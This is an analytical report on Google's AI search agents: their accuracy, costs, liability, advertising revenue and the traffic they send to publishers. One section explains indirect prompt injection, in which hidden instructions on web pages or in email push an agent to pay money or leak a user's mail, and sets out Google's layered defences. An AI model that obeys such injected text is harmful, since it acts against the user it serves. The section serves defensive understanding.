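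Mistakes can also spread between threads. If ten agents use the same model and memory, one wrong note about the user's moving date could disrupt the flat hunt, the van and the broadband at once. The average number of failures might stay the same, but they would cluster, so the user would have several good weeks and then a very bad one.

### How accurate Google's AI answers are

The most widely reported measurement of errors in Google's AI answers comes from Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, and Webb (2026) described the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It used GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered correctly, and its own model to compare every claim with the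 passages the overview cited.

The tests ran in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Another 52% were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support.

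An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi compared claims only with the exact passages Google linked to, so the evidence may have been elsewhere on the page. It also could not see what text Gemini had used. Oumi checked its own model's judgements by hand on only a small sample, which included 25 accurate overviews.

On 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6% with the newer model, but the share that were correct and fully supported also fell, from 52% to 38%. Correct answers became harder to confirm, which is a problem for an agent manager because links are one of the main ways users can check finished work.

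Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. On the errors, Webb noted that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original scores on Google's own corrected version of the test. The second objection is stronger, because OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be difficult and most people ask Google easier questions.

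It also undermines the huge error totals in the press. Nobody has counted the errors in ordinary searches. TechSpot calculated 57 million wrong answers an hour by applying a 10% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search is a hard quiz question and shows an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, put the total at up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. In May, Sims (2026), in *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image*, wrote of tens of millions of false statements a day, probably a slip for "an hour".

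Oumi tested single answers. An agent might do better, because it has more time to open several pages and compare them than an overview written in a second or two. It might also do worse, because it may rely on several facts at once. If a plan depends on five independent facts and each is right 91% of the time, all five are right only 62% of the time. A shop's opening hours should be easier to get right than a SimpleQA question, so the real figure for most errands is probably higher.

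### Consistency and guessing

A thread that runs every morning has to get the same simple things right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of reliability at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

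The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

These figures probably overstate how often people would see errors in daily use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. They also left out tools and tasks with several steps, so the 86% doesn't measure how often a Search agent would succeed.

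Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. This matters for agents that work from screenshots, because choosing the right day on a calendar or a seat on a theatre plan is partly a visual task. An agent that orders through a protocol avoids this weakness because it receives the date and price as text.

An agent will also meet questions it can't answer. If it can't find a hotel's cancellation policy and reports that, the user can ring the hotel, but if it guesses, the user may book a room they can't cancel.

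In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis used a test of factual knowledge to measure how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's missed questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model, and at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

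The rate leaves out how much each model knows. The firm's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so it is possible to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. Argon's caution is attractive for unattended work, but an agent that gave up on half of its tasks would not be very useful.

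The test measures recall, while a Search agent would normally look the fact up. A model that flags gaps in its recall may also flag an unclear web page, but the test does not cover that. The model behind a product can also change quickly. Argon came out on 30 September, and seven weeks later Google replaced it in the Gemini app with Gemini 4 Neon (Constantin, 2026, *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'*). A six-month thread may therefore run on several models that behave differently.

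### Prompt injection

Attackers cause some mistakes deliberately. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that an AI agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one long text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words came from the user. An agent might therefore obey an order in a hotel review that a person would ignore.

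Google considers indirect prompt injection the main new threat to every browser with an agent. In this kind of attack, text on a web page contains instructions meant to manipulate the agent. The text can be on a malicious site, but it can also be in a customer review or in another company's material embedded in a page, so a respectable shop may host an attack without knowing it. The attacker might want the agent to make a payment or pass on private data.

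Email is an even easier route for attackers, because anyone can send one. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduces the problem with the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize their latest messages.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. An attack on an information agent in Search could produce a false alert or a misleading link, but the user would still decide whether to act on it. Tasks can read private mail, visit unfamiliar websites and send messages. The programmer Simon Willison calls that combination the "lethal trifecta" because an attacker can use a website to make the agent read the user's mail and send out its contents.

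### How Google protects its agents

In December 2025, Google described its defences for the agent in Chrome. Some are fixed rules in the browser, and others are AI models that are usually right.

Chrome limits which sites the agent may read and which it may act on during a task. If the user asks for a charger, the agent doesn't need to open their bank's website, and Chrome can withhold data from sites outside the permitted set. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the agent must also ask the user before it opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. Chrome fills in the password itself, so the model never receives it.

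A separate Gemini model, the "user alignment critic", checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. Google designed it to work from a description of the action instead of the page, so that an attacker's text can't easily mislead both the agent and the critic. Another model checks web addresses before the agent visits them, and a classifier looks for injected instructions.

The fixed rules are more dependable than the classifiers. Attackers can keep rewording their text until it gets past a classifier, even one that catches 99% of attacks. A rule that Chrome must ask the user before every payment works even when an attack has completely compromised the model, provided the user reads the question.

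In 2025, Google listed five layers of defence in its Gemini assistant, including classifiers, the removal of suspicious links and a request for the user's confirmation. Google also employs people to attack its own products, according to the company's account of its work on Gmail and Docs. Outsiders can earn up to $20,000 for showing they can breach the security limits of Chrome's agent, for example by making it act without confirmation (The Hacker News, 2025).

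Measured results are scarce and getting old. SecurityWeek reported on a Google DeepMind experiment with an automated attack that tries many wordings, drops the ones that fail and improves the rest. In an email test, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks. That is a big improvement, but an assistant that fails against more than half of such attacks needs other protection. The figures are for models from 2025, and Google does not seem to have published comparable ones for Gemini 4 or Tasks. In March 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported a public contest in which attackers beat all 13 leading models at least some of the time.

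Several imperfect layers can still add up to good protection. Suppose an attack gets past the model 54% of the time, past a classifier 10% of the time and past the user 30% of the time. If these chances were independent, fewer than 2% of attacks would succeed:

0.54 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.016

A competent attacker will look for wording that defeats all the layers at once, so the true figure would be higher. Google aims to make attacks difficult and expensive, and it calls prompt injection an open problem.

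### How often an agent should ask

Google's defences against both accidents and attacks rely on checking with the user at important moments. Each check can catch a mistake, but it also takes some of the attention the user hoped to save, so under the fan-out formula each person can manage fewer agents.

Ten threads of 20 steps make 200 steps, and at 98% accuracy about four would go wrong. If the agents asked about every step and the user took ten seconds to answer each time, answering would take about 33 minutes. Few people would read the hundredth question as carefully as the first, and a user who caught half of the mistakes would still miss about two.

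Now suppose each agent asks the user once, just before it commits them to anything, and the user spends a minute reading each full order, or ten minutes in total. About three of the ten orders are wrong, and a user who spots 90% of wrong orders would usually catch all three. Asking fewer questions can therefore be safer as well as quicker, if each question comes just before the commitment and shows the full order.

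In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70% of the warnings that a site's connection might not be secure, compared with 33% for Firefox users. The gap suggests that the design of a warning matters, although the browsers' users differed too. Many of the warnings were false alarms, and people would develop the same habit of clicking "Yes" to an agent that is nearly always right.

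The cost of a mistake is a sensible guide to when an agent should ask the user before acting. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and returning a charger costs the user $10 in postage and trouble, the average loss is 20 cents per order. A minute of the user's time, at $20 an hour, is worth 33 cents, so asking costs more than it saves. At the same error rate, the average loss on a nonrefundable $400 hotel room is $8, which easily justifies a minute's check.

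Google's rule is simpler: the agent must ask the user before any purchase. That is probably right for a new product, because people want a say in how an agent spends their money even when a mistake would cost little. The rule doesn't catch mistakes that involve no payment or message, such as rejecting a good flat.

Setting limits on an agent can reduce how often it has to ask permission. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to approved folders and network connections had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. A shopper could similarly set a spending limit and list trusted shops that take returns. The agent could act alone within those limits and would ask about everything else.

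An agent misled by an attack may describe the order wrongly when it asks the user to approve it. The user is safer if the browser or the payment system fills in the shop's name, the item and the total directly from the order.

### Who is liable for a wrong order

A user whose agent orders the wrong charger has probably bought it, and in most cases will probably be the first who has to deal with the mistake. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

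The same law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a shop's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct them. Most checkouts show the order before the buyer confirms it, so this exception usually wouldn't apply. It is also unclear whether the law would treat a mistake by the buyer's AI agent as the buyer's own.

Credit card protections may not help either. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but a user who told an agent to buy a charger has authorized a purchase, even if the agent chose badly. Someone whose agent paid a stranger because of a prompt injection would have a better case. The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol could settle some of these disputes.

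The buyer's right to return a purchase often matters more than who was to blame for the mistake. In Britain and the European Union, people have 14 days to cancel most online purchases of goods without giving a reason. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms or concerts on fixed dates, which agents are likely to book. The United States has no such general right for online purchases, so buyers there depend on the shop's policy.

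Recovering the money from Google would be hard. The 2024 version of its American terms of service limited its total liability, where the law allows, to the greater of $200 or the fees the user had paid for the service in the previous year. For someone using a free agent, the limit would be $200.

Companies have less protection when their own agent misleads a customer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a shop should be liable if its sales agent gives a buyer's agent the wrong delivery date.

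Google's position is different because it isn't the seller. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the shopping agent as a tool of the person using it. That decision was about access to computers. If courts apply the same idea to contracts, a user whose agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend will have to pay for it unless the hotel or Google chooses to help.

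## Computing costs, advertising and visits to websites

Google pays for the computing behind every check an agent makes, and by December 2026 it offered several of its agents for free. For example, a shopper who wants a quiet washing machine for less than $700 might ask an agent to watch prices for a month and recommend one.

In the past the shopper would have done the searching. Google sold advertisements beside the results, shops found a customer, and review sites that had tested the machines earned money from the visit. When an agent reads the pages instead, each of these businesses needs another way to earn money from the same purchase.

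### What a month of checking costs

An agent assumed to check once an hour would run 24 times a day, or about 720 times a month. Ten such agents would run about 7,200 times a month. Without an agent, the shopper might have searched 15 times that month and bought the same machine.

One check can also involve several searches, since AI Mode splits each request into many, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining AI Mode*. With eight searches per check, the checks on the washing machine would take 5,760 searches a month.

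Google does not publish what an AI Mode response costs. If each check cost a tenth of a cent, an agent that checks hourly would cost 72 cents a month and ten would cost $7.20. At one cent a check, ten agents would cost $72 a month, far more than the $19.99 a subscriber pays for AI Pro.

If 100 million of AI Mode's billion users each ran one agent that checked hourly, Google would have to handle 72 billion checks a month. If each ran ten, the total would be 720 billion, more than the roughly 417 billion searches people make each month, based on Google's 2025 figure of five trillion a year.

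Google can avoid most of this work in several ways. An ordinary program can check whether a price has changed and call the AI model only when it has. If one check in 20 finds a change, the model runs 36 times a month instead of 720. Many shoppers also want the same facts, so Google can read a shop's price once and compare it with thousands of requests. Its index of the web gives it an advantage over an agent that visits every page separately for each user.

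Google could also limit computing costs by running some agent tasks when it has spare capacity. It needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and some of them are used less at night. An ordinary search has to run immediately, but an hourly price check can be delayed because nobody is waiting for it.

### Chips, memory and permits

Money alone can't remove the limits on Google's supply of computing power. Pichai told Cheeky Pint in April that Google's capital spending had grown from about $30 billion a year to a planned $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Collison suggested that Google couldn't spend $400 billion even if it wanted to, because the components didn't exist. Pichai added that Google couldn't find enough electricians either.

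Pichai described the supply of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, as a fundamental constraint. He considered memory one of the most critical components and saw no way for the leading makers to greatly expand capacity in the short term. He thought the energy problem was easier to solve than permitting, and he admired how fast China builds.

These shortages force Google to choose between uses. Pichai said he felt the question of how to allocate capital more than ever because of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Even Waymo, its driverless taxi company, needs them. A chip that is checking washing machine prices for free can't serve a paying cloud customer at the same time. Those customers want a great deal of computing. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net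 income* (2026).

Alphabet's spending has since grown, reaching $51.4 billion in the third quarter, according to The Register's report in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). About two thirds of that was for servers and networking equipment. A full year at that rate would cost about $206 billion, well above the range Pichai gave in April. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reported that Alphabet has also signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments.

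Meanwhile, each AI response is getting cheaper to produce. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April, Pichai (2026) said that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. In July, he told investors that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch, even though Google had added more advanced abilities.

A 30% saving lets Google produce 43% more responses for the same money. That helps when people use a service a little more each year, but it is small compared with an increase from 15 searches to 720 checks. On the podcast, Pichai expected engineers to make "these things" 30 times more efficient. At that efficiency, 720 checks would cost as much as 24 do today, close to the number of searches the shopper would have done by hand. The hourly agent looks affordable for most users if he is right, but expensive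 to give away if the savings stop at 30%.

Neither of Google's figures measures a whole task. An agent that opens 20 pages to buy a washing machine produces many responses, so the task can cost more even as each response gets cheaper.

### How Google earns from a search

When someone types "washing machine" into Google, shops compete in an automatic auction for the advertising spaces on the page. Each shop sets in advance the most it will pay for a click. Google ranks the advertisements by bid and quality, including how likely people are to click on them. It generally charges a shop only if someone clicks on its advertisement.

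Google earns nothing from most searches, such as those for tomorrow's weather, because companies don't want to advertise beside the results. Dividing its 2026 Search revenue by its 2025 count of searches gives an average of about five cents a search, but Google earns far more than that from a search for washing machines.

In a made-up example, the Chicago shopper makes 15 searches over the month and clicks on four advertisements at $2 each, which earns Google $8. With an agent, they make one request and read one recommendation. Google then earns $2 if they follow a sponsored link to the shop at the usual price, or nothing if they follow an unpaid link.

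The agent can't make up the difference by clicking on advertisements itself. Google does not charge advertisers for clicks it identifies as coming from automated clicking tools, and shops would not want to pay for visits from an agent that has no money to spend.

But a click from the agent's shortlist may be worth more to the shop. If a shop makes $100 on a machine and one ordinary click in 50 leads to a sale, each click is worth $2. Someone who arrives after a month of comparison is much more likely to buy. If one such click in ten leads to a sale, each is worth $10, and the shop could pay $8 for it and still profit. Google would then earn as much from one click as it used to earn from four.

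An agent would not necessarily destroy the advertising business, but the price per click would have to rise enough to roughly offset the fall in clicks.

### Search revenue in 2026

Google's 2026 results show how far this has happened across all of Search, most of which is still ordinary searching.

| Quarter of 2026 | Growth in Search revenue over a year | What Pichai reported about use |
|---|---|---|
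| First | 19% | Queries at an all-time high |
| Second | 17% | Record use during the football World Cup |
| Third | 12% | Fastest growth in queries for five years |

Google Search's revenue growth eased in the second quarter after four quarters of acceleration, according to *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026). Revenue was $63.27 billion in that quarter and $63.35 billion in the next, a rise of about 0.1%, compared with about 4% between the same two quarters a year earlier.

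Alphabet's full quarterly filing separates the number of clicks from their price. In the third quarter, people clicked on 8% more advertisements than a year earlier, and the average price of a click rose 4%, Rijo reported. Together these account for the growth in revenue:

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12, or growth of 12%

Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price again rose 4%, so the slowdown came from clicks. Google hasn't said how fast queries grew, but if they grew by more than 8%, the average search led to fewer paid clicks than a year earlier.

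The measure is imperfect because "paid clicks" also include clicks on advertisements in Gmail, Maps and Google Play. But it does not yet show a shift to fewer, more expensive clicks, which could pay for an agent.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after the results, erasing nearly $500 billion of its market value, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Alphabet's operating income had risen 30%, and its net income fell largely because of losses on investments. But investors had learned that more searching no longer brought in as much extra money as they had expected.

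### Whether AI Mode adds searches or replaces them

On the October call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed part of the slowdown to "lower monetization" in AI Mode, meaning that its searches earn less on average than ordinary ones. The Register presents this as the cause of the slowdown, while Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, describes it as one reason among others. In 2025 Schindler had said that AI Overviews earned at about the same rate as ordinary results. A conversation in AI Mode has far fewer obvious places for advertisements than the ordinary results page, which has room for them above and below an AI Overview.

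Schindler also told investors, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that many AI Mode queries come from people at an early stage of a purchase, whom Google might otherwise not have reached. He added that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not have made most of these searches without AI Mode.

That second claim is less reassuring than it sounds. AI Mode adds to revenue only if the money from its queries exceeds the money lost on the ordinary searches they replace. The largest share of its queries that can replace ordinary searches before Google loses money is:

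break-even share = revenue per AI Mode query ÷ revenue per ordinary search

If an AI Mode query earns one cent and the search it replaces would have earned five, Google breaks even when 20% of AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches. Schindler's statement that a "majority" are new is consistent with a replacement share of anything up to 50%. At 40%, every 100 AI Mode queries would bring in $1 and cost Google $2 in lost advertising. If an AI Mode query earned half as much as an ordinary search, Google would at least break even as long as a majority of AI Mode queries were new.

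Google has published neither number. Schindler's explanation suggests that some replacement is taking place, because purely additional searches could not have reduced revenue, however little they earned. He may only have meant that revenue grew more slowly than queries, in which case AI Mode could still be adding to revenue.

Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argued that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue, and that all but one of the reasons Google gave for the slowdown are temporary. An agent would make the problem harder, because Google can show a person advertisements several times in one AI Mode conversation, while nobody is looking at the washing machine agent for most of the month.

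### Advertisements in AI Mode

Google has been adding advertising to AI Mode since May 2025. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026, the day of the results, Google extended the advertisements from the United States to ten more countries, including Australia, Canada, India and Nigeria, with Brazil, Mexico and Britain to follow by the end of the year. In the United States, Google also began showing them in replies to follow-up questions. Someone who starts by asking "how do I wash wool?" and ends by asking "which machine is best for it?" can now see an advertisement when it becomes relevant.

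Another format lets the advertisement answer questions, as Abu-Fadel (2026) explains in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*. Google promises advertisers on its page *Ads in AI Mode* that "your brand doesn't just show up - it answers". A shopper could ask a manufacturer's advertisement whether a machine fits under a 34-inch worktop. The manufacturer probably knows the answer, but it is a poor source on whether a rival's machine is quieter.

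Google reported that people click on sponsored products in AI Mode's product lists about as often as on unpaid ones. Schwartz found that plausible for product pictures and wondered about text links. Similar click rates suggest that people don't avoid the advertisements, but don't show how much Google earns, because both rates could be low if people rarely click on anything in AI Mode.

A shopper who decides what to buy after three searches instead of 15 sees fewer advertisements. Yet Google uses faster decisions to attract advertisers, citing a survey it commissioned from Ipsos. In that survey, 75% of people reported making faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode, according to PPC Land.

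### What Google could sell when an agent chooses

A shopper wants an AI agent to rank washing machines by noise, price and reliability, but a shop would like to pay for a higher place in the ranking. Putting a labelled advertisement beside the shortlist keeps paid placement separate from the agent's ranking, as long as a person reads the shortlist. If the agent also buys the machine, the shopper may never see the "Sponsored" label.

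Discounts fit an agent better. Google's Direct Offers format lets shops present a special offer inside an AI Mode response, and Google said in May that travel companies such as Booking and Expedia would soon do the same while people plan trips. If a shop cuts a $680 machine to $640, the agent can fairly move it up the list, since the shopper pays less. But Google might show only the offers of shops that advertise with it, and leave out an equally good price elsewhere.

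Google's third option is to charge a commission on each sale. At 2%, it would earn $13 on a $650 machine, more than from the four clicks. But Google would then earn more if the shopper bought a more expensive machine, or bought from a shop that pays 4% instead of one that pays nothing. The shopper could not easily tell if Google's agent slightly favored expensive machines or higher-paying shops. Google would have to keep commissions from influencing its agents' rankings, and let outsiders test whether they did.

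Choosing what to recommend is delicate even without payments. In a May 2026 interview for The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Nilay Patel showed Pichai the results for "best Chromebook" on his phone. An AI Overview recommended one laptop, sponsored products followed, and then a Reddit discussion and a news site each gave a different answer. Pichai conceded that the result was "probably more opinionated than it should be", PPC Land (2026) reported. A person who scrolls down can see this disagreement, but would not see it if an agent reported only its final choice.

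Subscriptions avoid the conflict because the user pays. Alphabet had 350 million paid subscriptions by April, mostly for YouTube and Google One, its storage and AI plans. That number is small compared with the billions of people who use Search for free.

### Google's reasons to protect Search

Pedro Dias, a search consultant, argued in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google* (October 2026) that Google's incentives favour protecting Search. The washing machine example supports his argument. An agent that replaces four paid clicks costs Google $8 in advertising revenue, while a company with no search advertising could offer the same agent without that loss. Search brought in almost exactly half of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter, so even a small fall in revenue per shopper would be expensive.

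Google's products are consistent with this. The agent that can complete a purchase is in the Gemini app, while Search usually sends the user to a shop's or restaurant's own page for the last step. There are other good explanations, such as that it is safer to let the user make the final click.

Some of Google's actions suggest the opposite. It expanded AI Mode to a billion users, although AI Mode earns less, and offered monitoring for free when it could have reserved it for subscribers. Two days after Schindler's remarks, someone posted a picture on X of Google without its AI Mode button, and Rijo (2026) asked in *Is AI Mode doomed?* whether Google was retreating or running a test. A test seems far more likely, because Google constantly tests changes to its pages and was expanding AI Mode's advertisements that same week.

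Google has probably accepted lower earnings per search because it fears losing users. If the shopper moves to another company's agent, Google loses the $8 anyway, along with every later search. Protecting Search therefore doesn't clearly give Google a reason to delay agents, but it does give Google a reason to prefer agents that keep people looking at a Google page, such as a shortlist or a dashboard, where it can sell something, over agents that finish the job without showing one.

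### The claim that Search is expanding

Pichai called this an "expansionary moment" on Cheeky Pint, meaning that AI was increasing what people could do, so one company's gain need not be another's loss. He pointed out that YouTube had done well since TikTok arrived, as Amazon had since Google arrived. He added that competition could become zero-sum for a company that stopped innovating.

His examples are large companies competing for growing markets. A site that reviews washing machines is in a different position because Google's answer uses the site's test results. The site pays to test 40 machines and earns the money back from readers who see its advertisements or follow its links to a shop.

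Google's figures show that people are using Search more. In July, Pichai said that AI Mode increases the total number of queries and that Google sends "billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search".

Google handles roughly 96 billion searches a week. If "billions" of clicks meant five billion, that would be about five clicks for every 100 searches, though many searches show no AI features. The click count also doesn't show how many people would have clicked on an ordinary result without an AI answer above it. A site owner needs that comparison to know whether AI has increased or reduced visits.

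Google told advertisers in the autumn that one search in six uses voice or images. But Rijo (2026) notes in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer* that Google's data from May gave this figure only for AI Mode in the United States.

### What studies of clicks and traffic found

In July 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published an analysis of almost 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time.

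The comparison is weak because the two groups of searches differ. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked a link even without a summary. Google objected that the searches were unrepresentative. Pew's design can't separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the question, so the true effect of summaries may be smaller than the difference between 15% and 8%.

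Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, partly addressed this problem in an April 2025 study. It compared click rates for 300,000 search terms, half of which produced an AI Overview, before and after AI Overviews became common. Click rates fell for both groups, but for terms with an AI Overview, the rate for the top ordinary result was 34.5% lower than the other group's trend would have predicted. Ahrefs repeated the work in a study published in February 2026 and found that the gap had grown to 58%.

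The result covers only the top position and mostly informational searches. It doesn't mean websites lost 58% of their visitors, because many searches show no overview and sites also get visitors from elsewhere.

Visit counts are closer to what publishers care about. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites, found that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 of them fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. The Reuters Institute published the figures in January 2026. The United States held a presidential election in November 2024, and news sites are unusually busy during elections, so part of the fall would have happened without AI.

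Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, found a smaller fall. Across 19 of its members, the median decline in visits from Google was 10% over eight weeks in May and June 2025, compared with a year earlier. The sample was small, but the association campaigns for publishers, which makes the modest result more believable.

Two widely repeated figures are easy to misread. PPC Land cites an 86% "collapse in organic traffic growth" at 800 British companies. That is a fall in growth, so a company whose traffic growth slowed from 14% to 2% a year would fit the description and still have more visitors than before. The same article reports that 69% of all Google queries ended without a click by mid-2025, up from 56% a year earlier, but those numbers, from the analytics firm Similarweb, are for news searches.

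Google disputes that clicks from Search to websites have fallen overall. Reid wrote in August 2025 that the total was "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that people were increasingly visiting forums, videos and podcasts. She published no data. Even if she is right, news and review sites could have lost many clicks to Reddit and YouTube without changing the total.

Together, these studies make it very likely that AI answers reduce clicks on the links below them. The loss varies greatly between sites, and none of the studies measured agents, which may send websites even fewer visitors.

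### Why searches can rise while visits fall

A site's visits from Google depend on three things:

visits = searches × share of searches in which the site appears × share of those in which people click

Suppose a review site appears in 10% of ten million monthly searches about household machines and gets a click from 10% of those, for 100,000 visits a month. If total searches then rise by 20% and AI answers cut the click rate to 5%, the site gets 60,000 visits a month, 40% fewer than before, even though Google can truthfully report record use. At the new click rate, searches would have to double from the original ten million for the site to keep its 100,000 visits.

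The site may also appear in a smaller share of searches. Many of the additional searches are follow-up questions, such as "would that one fit in a cupboard?", which AI Mode can answer from pages it has already found. Others are about topics the site has never covered.

An agent might read a site's noise tests once, use them in its recommendation and send the shopper directly to a shop. The site would have done much of the work behind the recommendation without gaining a reader. If the agent visits the page itself, the site may count a visit, but the agent doesn't look at advertisements and the site has to pay to serve the page.

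Shops are in a better position than review sites. A shop that used to need 50 visitors to sell one washing machine loses nothing if an agent sends it one visitor who buys. So the same change can be expansionary for Google and some shops while reducing the income of the review sites the agent uses to choose a machine. If enough of those sites stop testing machines, the agent's recommendations will get worse, so Google has its own reason to prevent that.

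Monitoring could bring some visits back. Someone who asks to hear about new tests of quiet washing machines gets an alert with links, perhaps to a site they would not have found otherwise. Google has not published how often people follow these links.

### Planning for no traffic from Google

Patel put the publishers' case to Pichai in the *Decoder* interview. Patel uses the term "Google Zero" for the point at which Google sends websites almost no visitors. Earlier in May, Roger Lynch, chief executive of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker* publisher Condé Nast, said in an interview that he had told his teams to plan as though search traffic did not exist.

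Condé Nast had overestimated its traffic from search three years in a row, so it stopped including any in its plans. This is a cautious way to budget, and the company may still expect some visitors from search. A publisher with famous magazines and many subscribers can plan this way more easily than a site that most readers find only when they search for a product, such as a washing machine.

According to PPC Land, Pichai replied that publishers understand their own businesses better than he does, and he was in no position to tell an iconic publisher how to plan. He did not dispute the trend Lynch described. He argued that publishers now get visitors from a much wider range of sources than a decade ago, and that "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and immediately returns to Google, are declining.

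Fewer bounces would be an improvement, but they can offset only part of the loss. Of every 100 people who used to visit the review site, perhaps 30 left at once and 70 read something. If 60 now come and only five leave at once, the site has 55 readers. The average visit is much better, but the site has lost about a fifth of its readers. Pichai's argument would fully answer the publishers' complaint only if nearly all the missing visitors were people who never read anything.

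### What control publishers have

A website can block Google's crawler, the program that copies pages for its index, but the site then disappears from Search as well. In the interview, Pichai mentioned a narrower setting, Google-Extended, which Google introduced in 2023. It lets a site opt out of having its pages used to train Gemini models. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, because Google treats those as part of Search.

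A site can keep its words out of Google's AI answers by blocking snippets, the lines of text that Google shows under a link. Blocking them also removes the description from the site's ordinary search result, which gives people less reason to click on it. Publishers complain that they cannot opt out of AI answers without also losing these descriptions.

In its antitrust case against Google, the US government asked for publishers to have a right to opt out, but Judge Mehta declined to order one in September 2025. That December, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Search.

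Britain's competition regulator came closest to a specific rule. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and similar features while staying in Search. Publishers would also be able to stop Google from using their content to train AI models for other purposes, and Google would have to credit them properly in its AI answers. Google responded that it was exploring a way for websites to opt out of the AI features in Search.

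The right to opt out of Google's AI answers is most useful to a site with content nobody else has. If ten sites have tested the same washing machine and one opts out, Google's AI can use the other nine. The site that opted out keeps its text out of the answer but gets no link there, and the shopper may never scroll down to its search listing. All ten would have a strong bargaining position if they opted out together, but each would do better by staying in while the others left.

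Payments could solve this, and in December 2025 Google started a pilot project that pays a few news publishers, including *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, to take part in AI features in Google News. These publishers are large and well known, and a small site that reviews washing machines has little chance of getting such an offer by itself. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 offers a model for collective payment. In exchange for an exemption from the law, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year to a single body that shares the money among news organizations, so even the smallest do not have to bargain alone.
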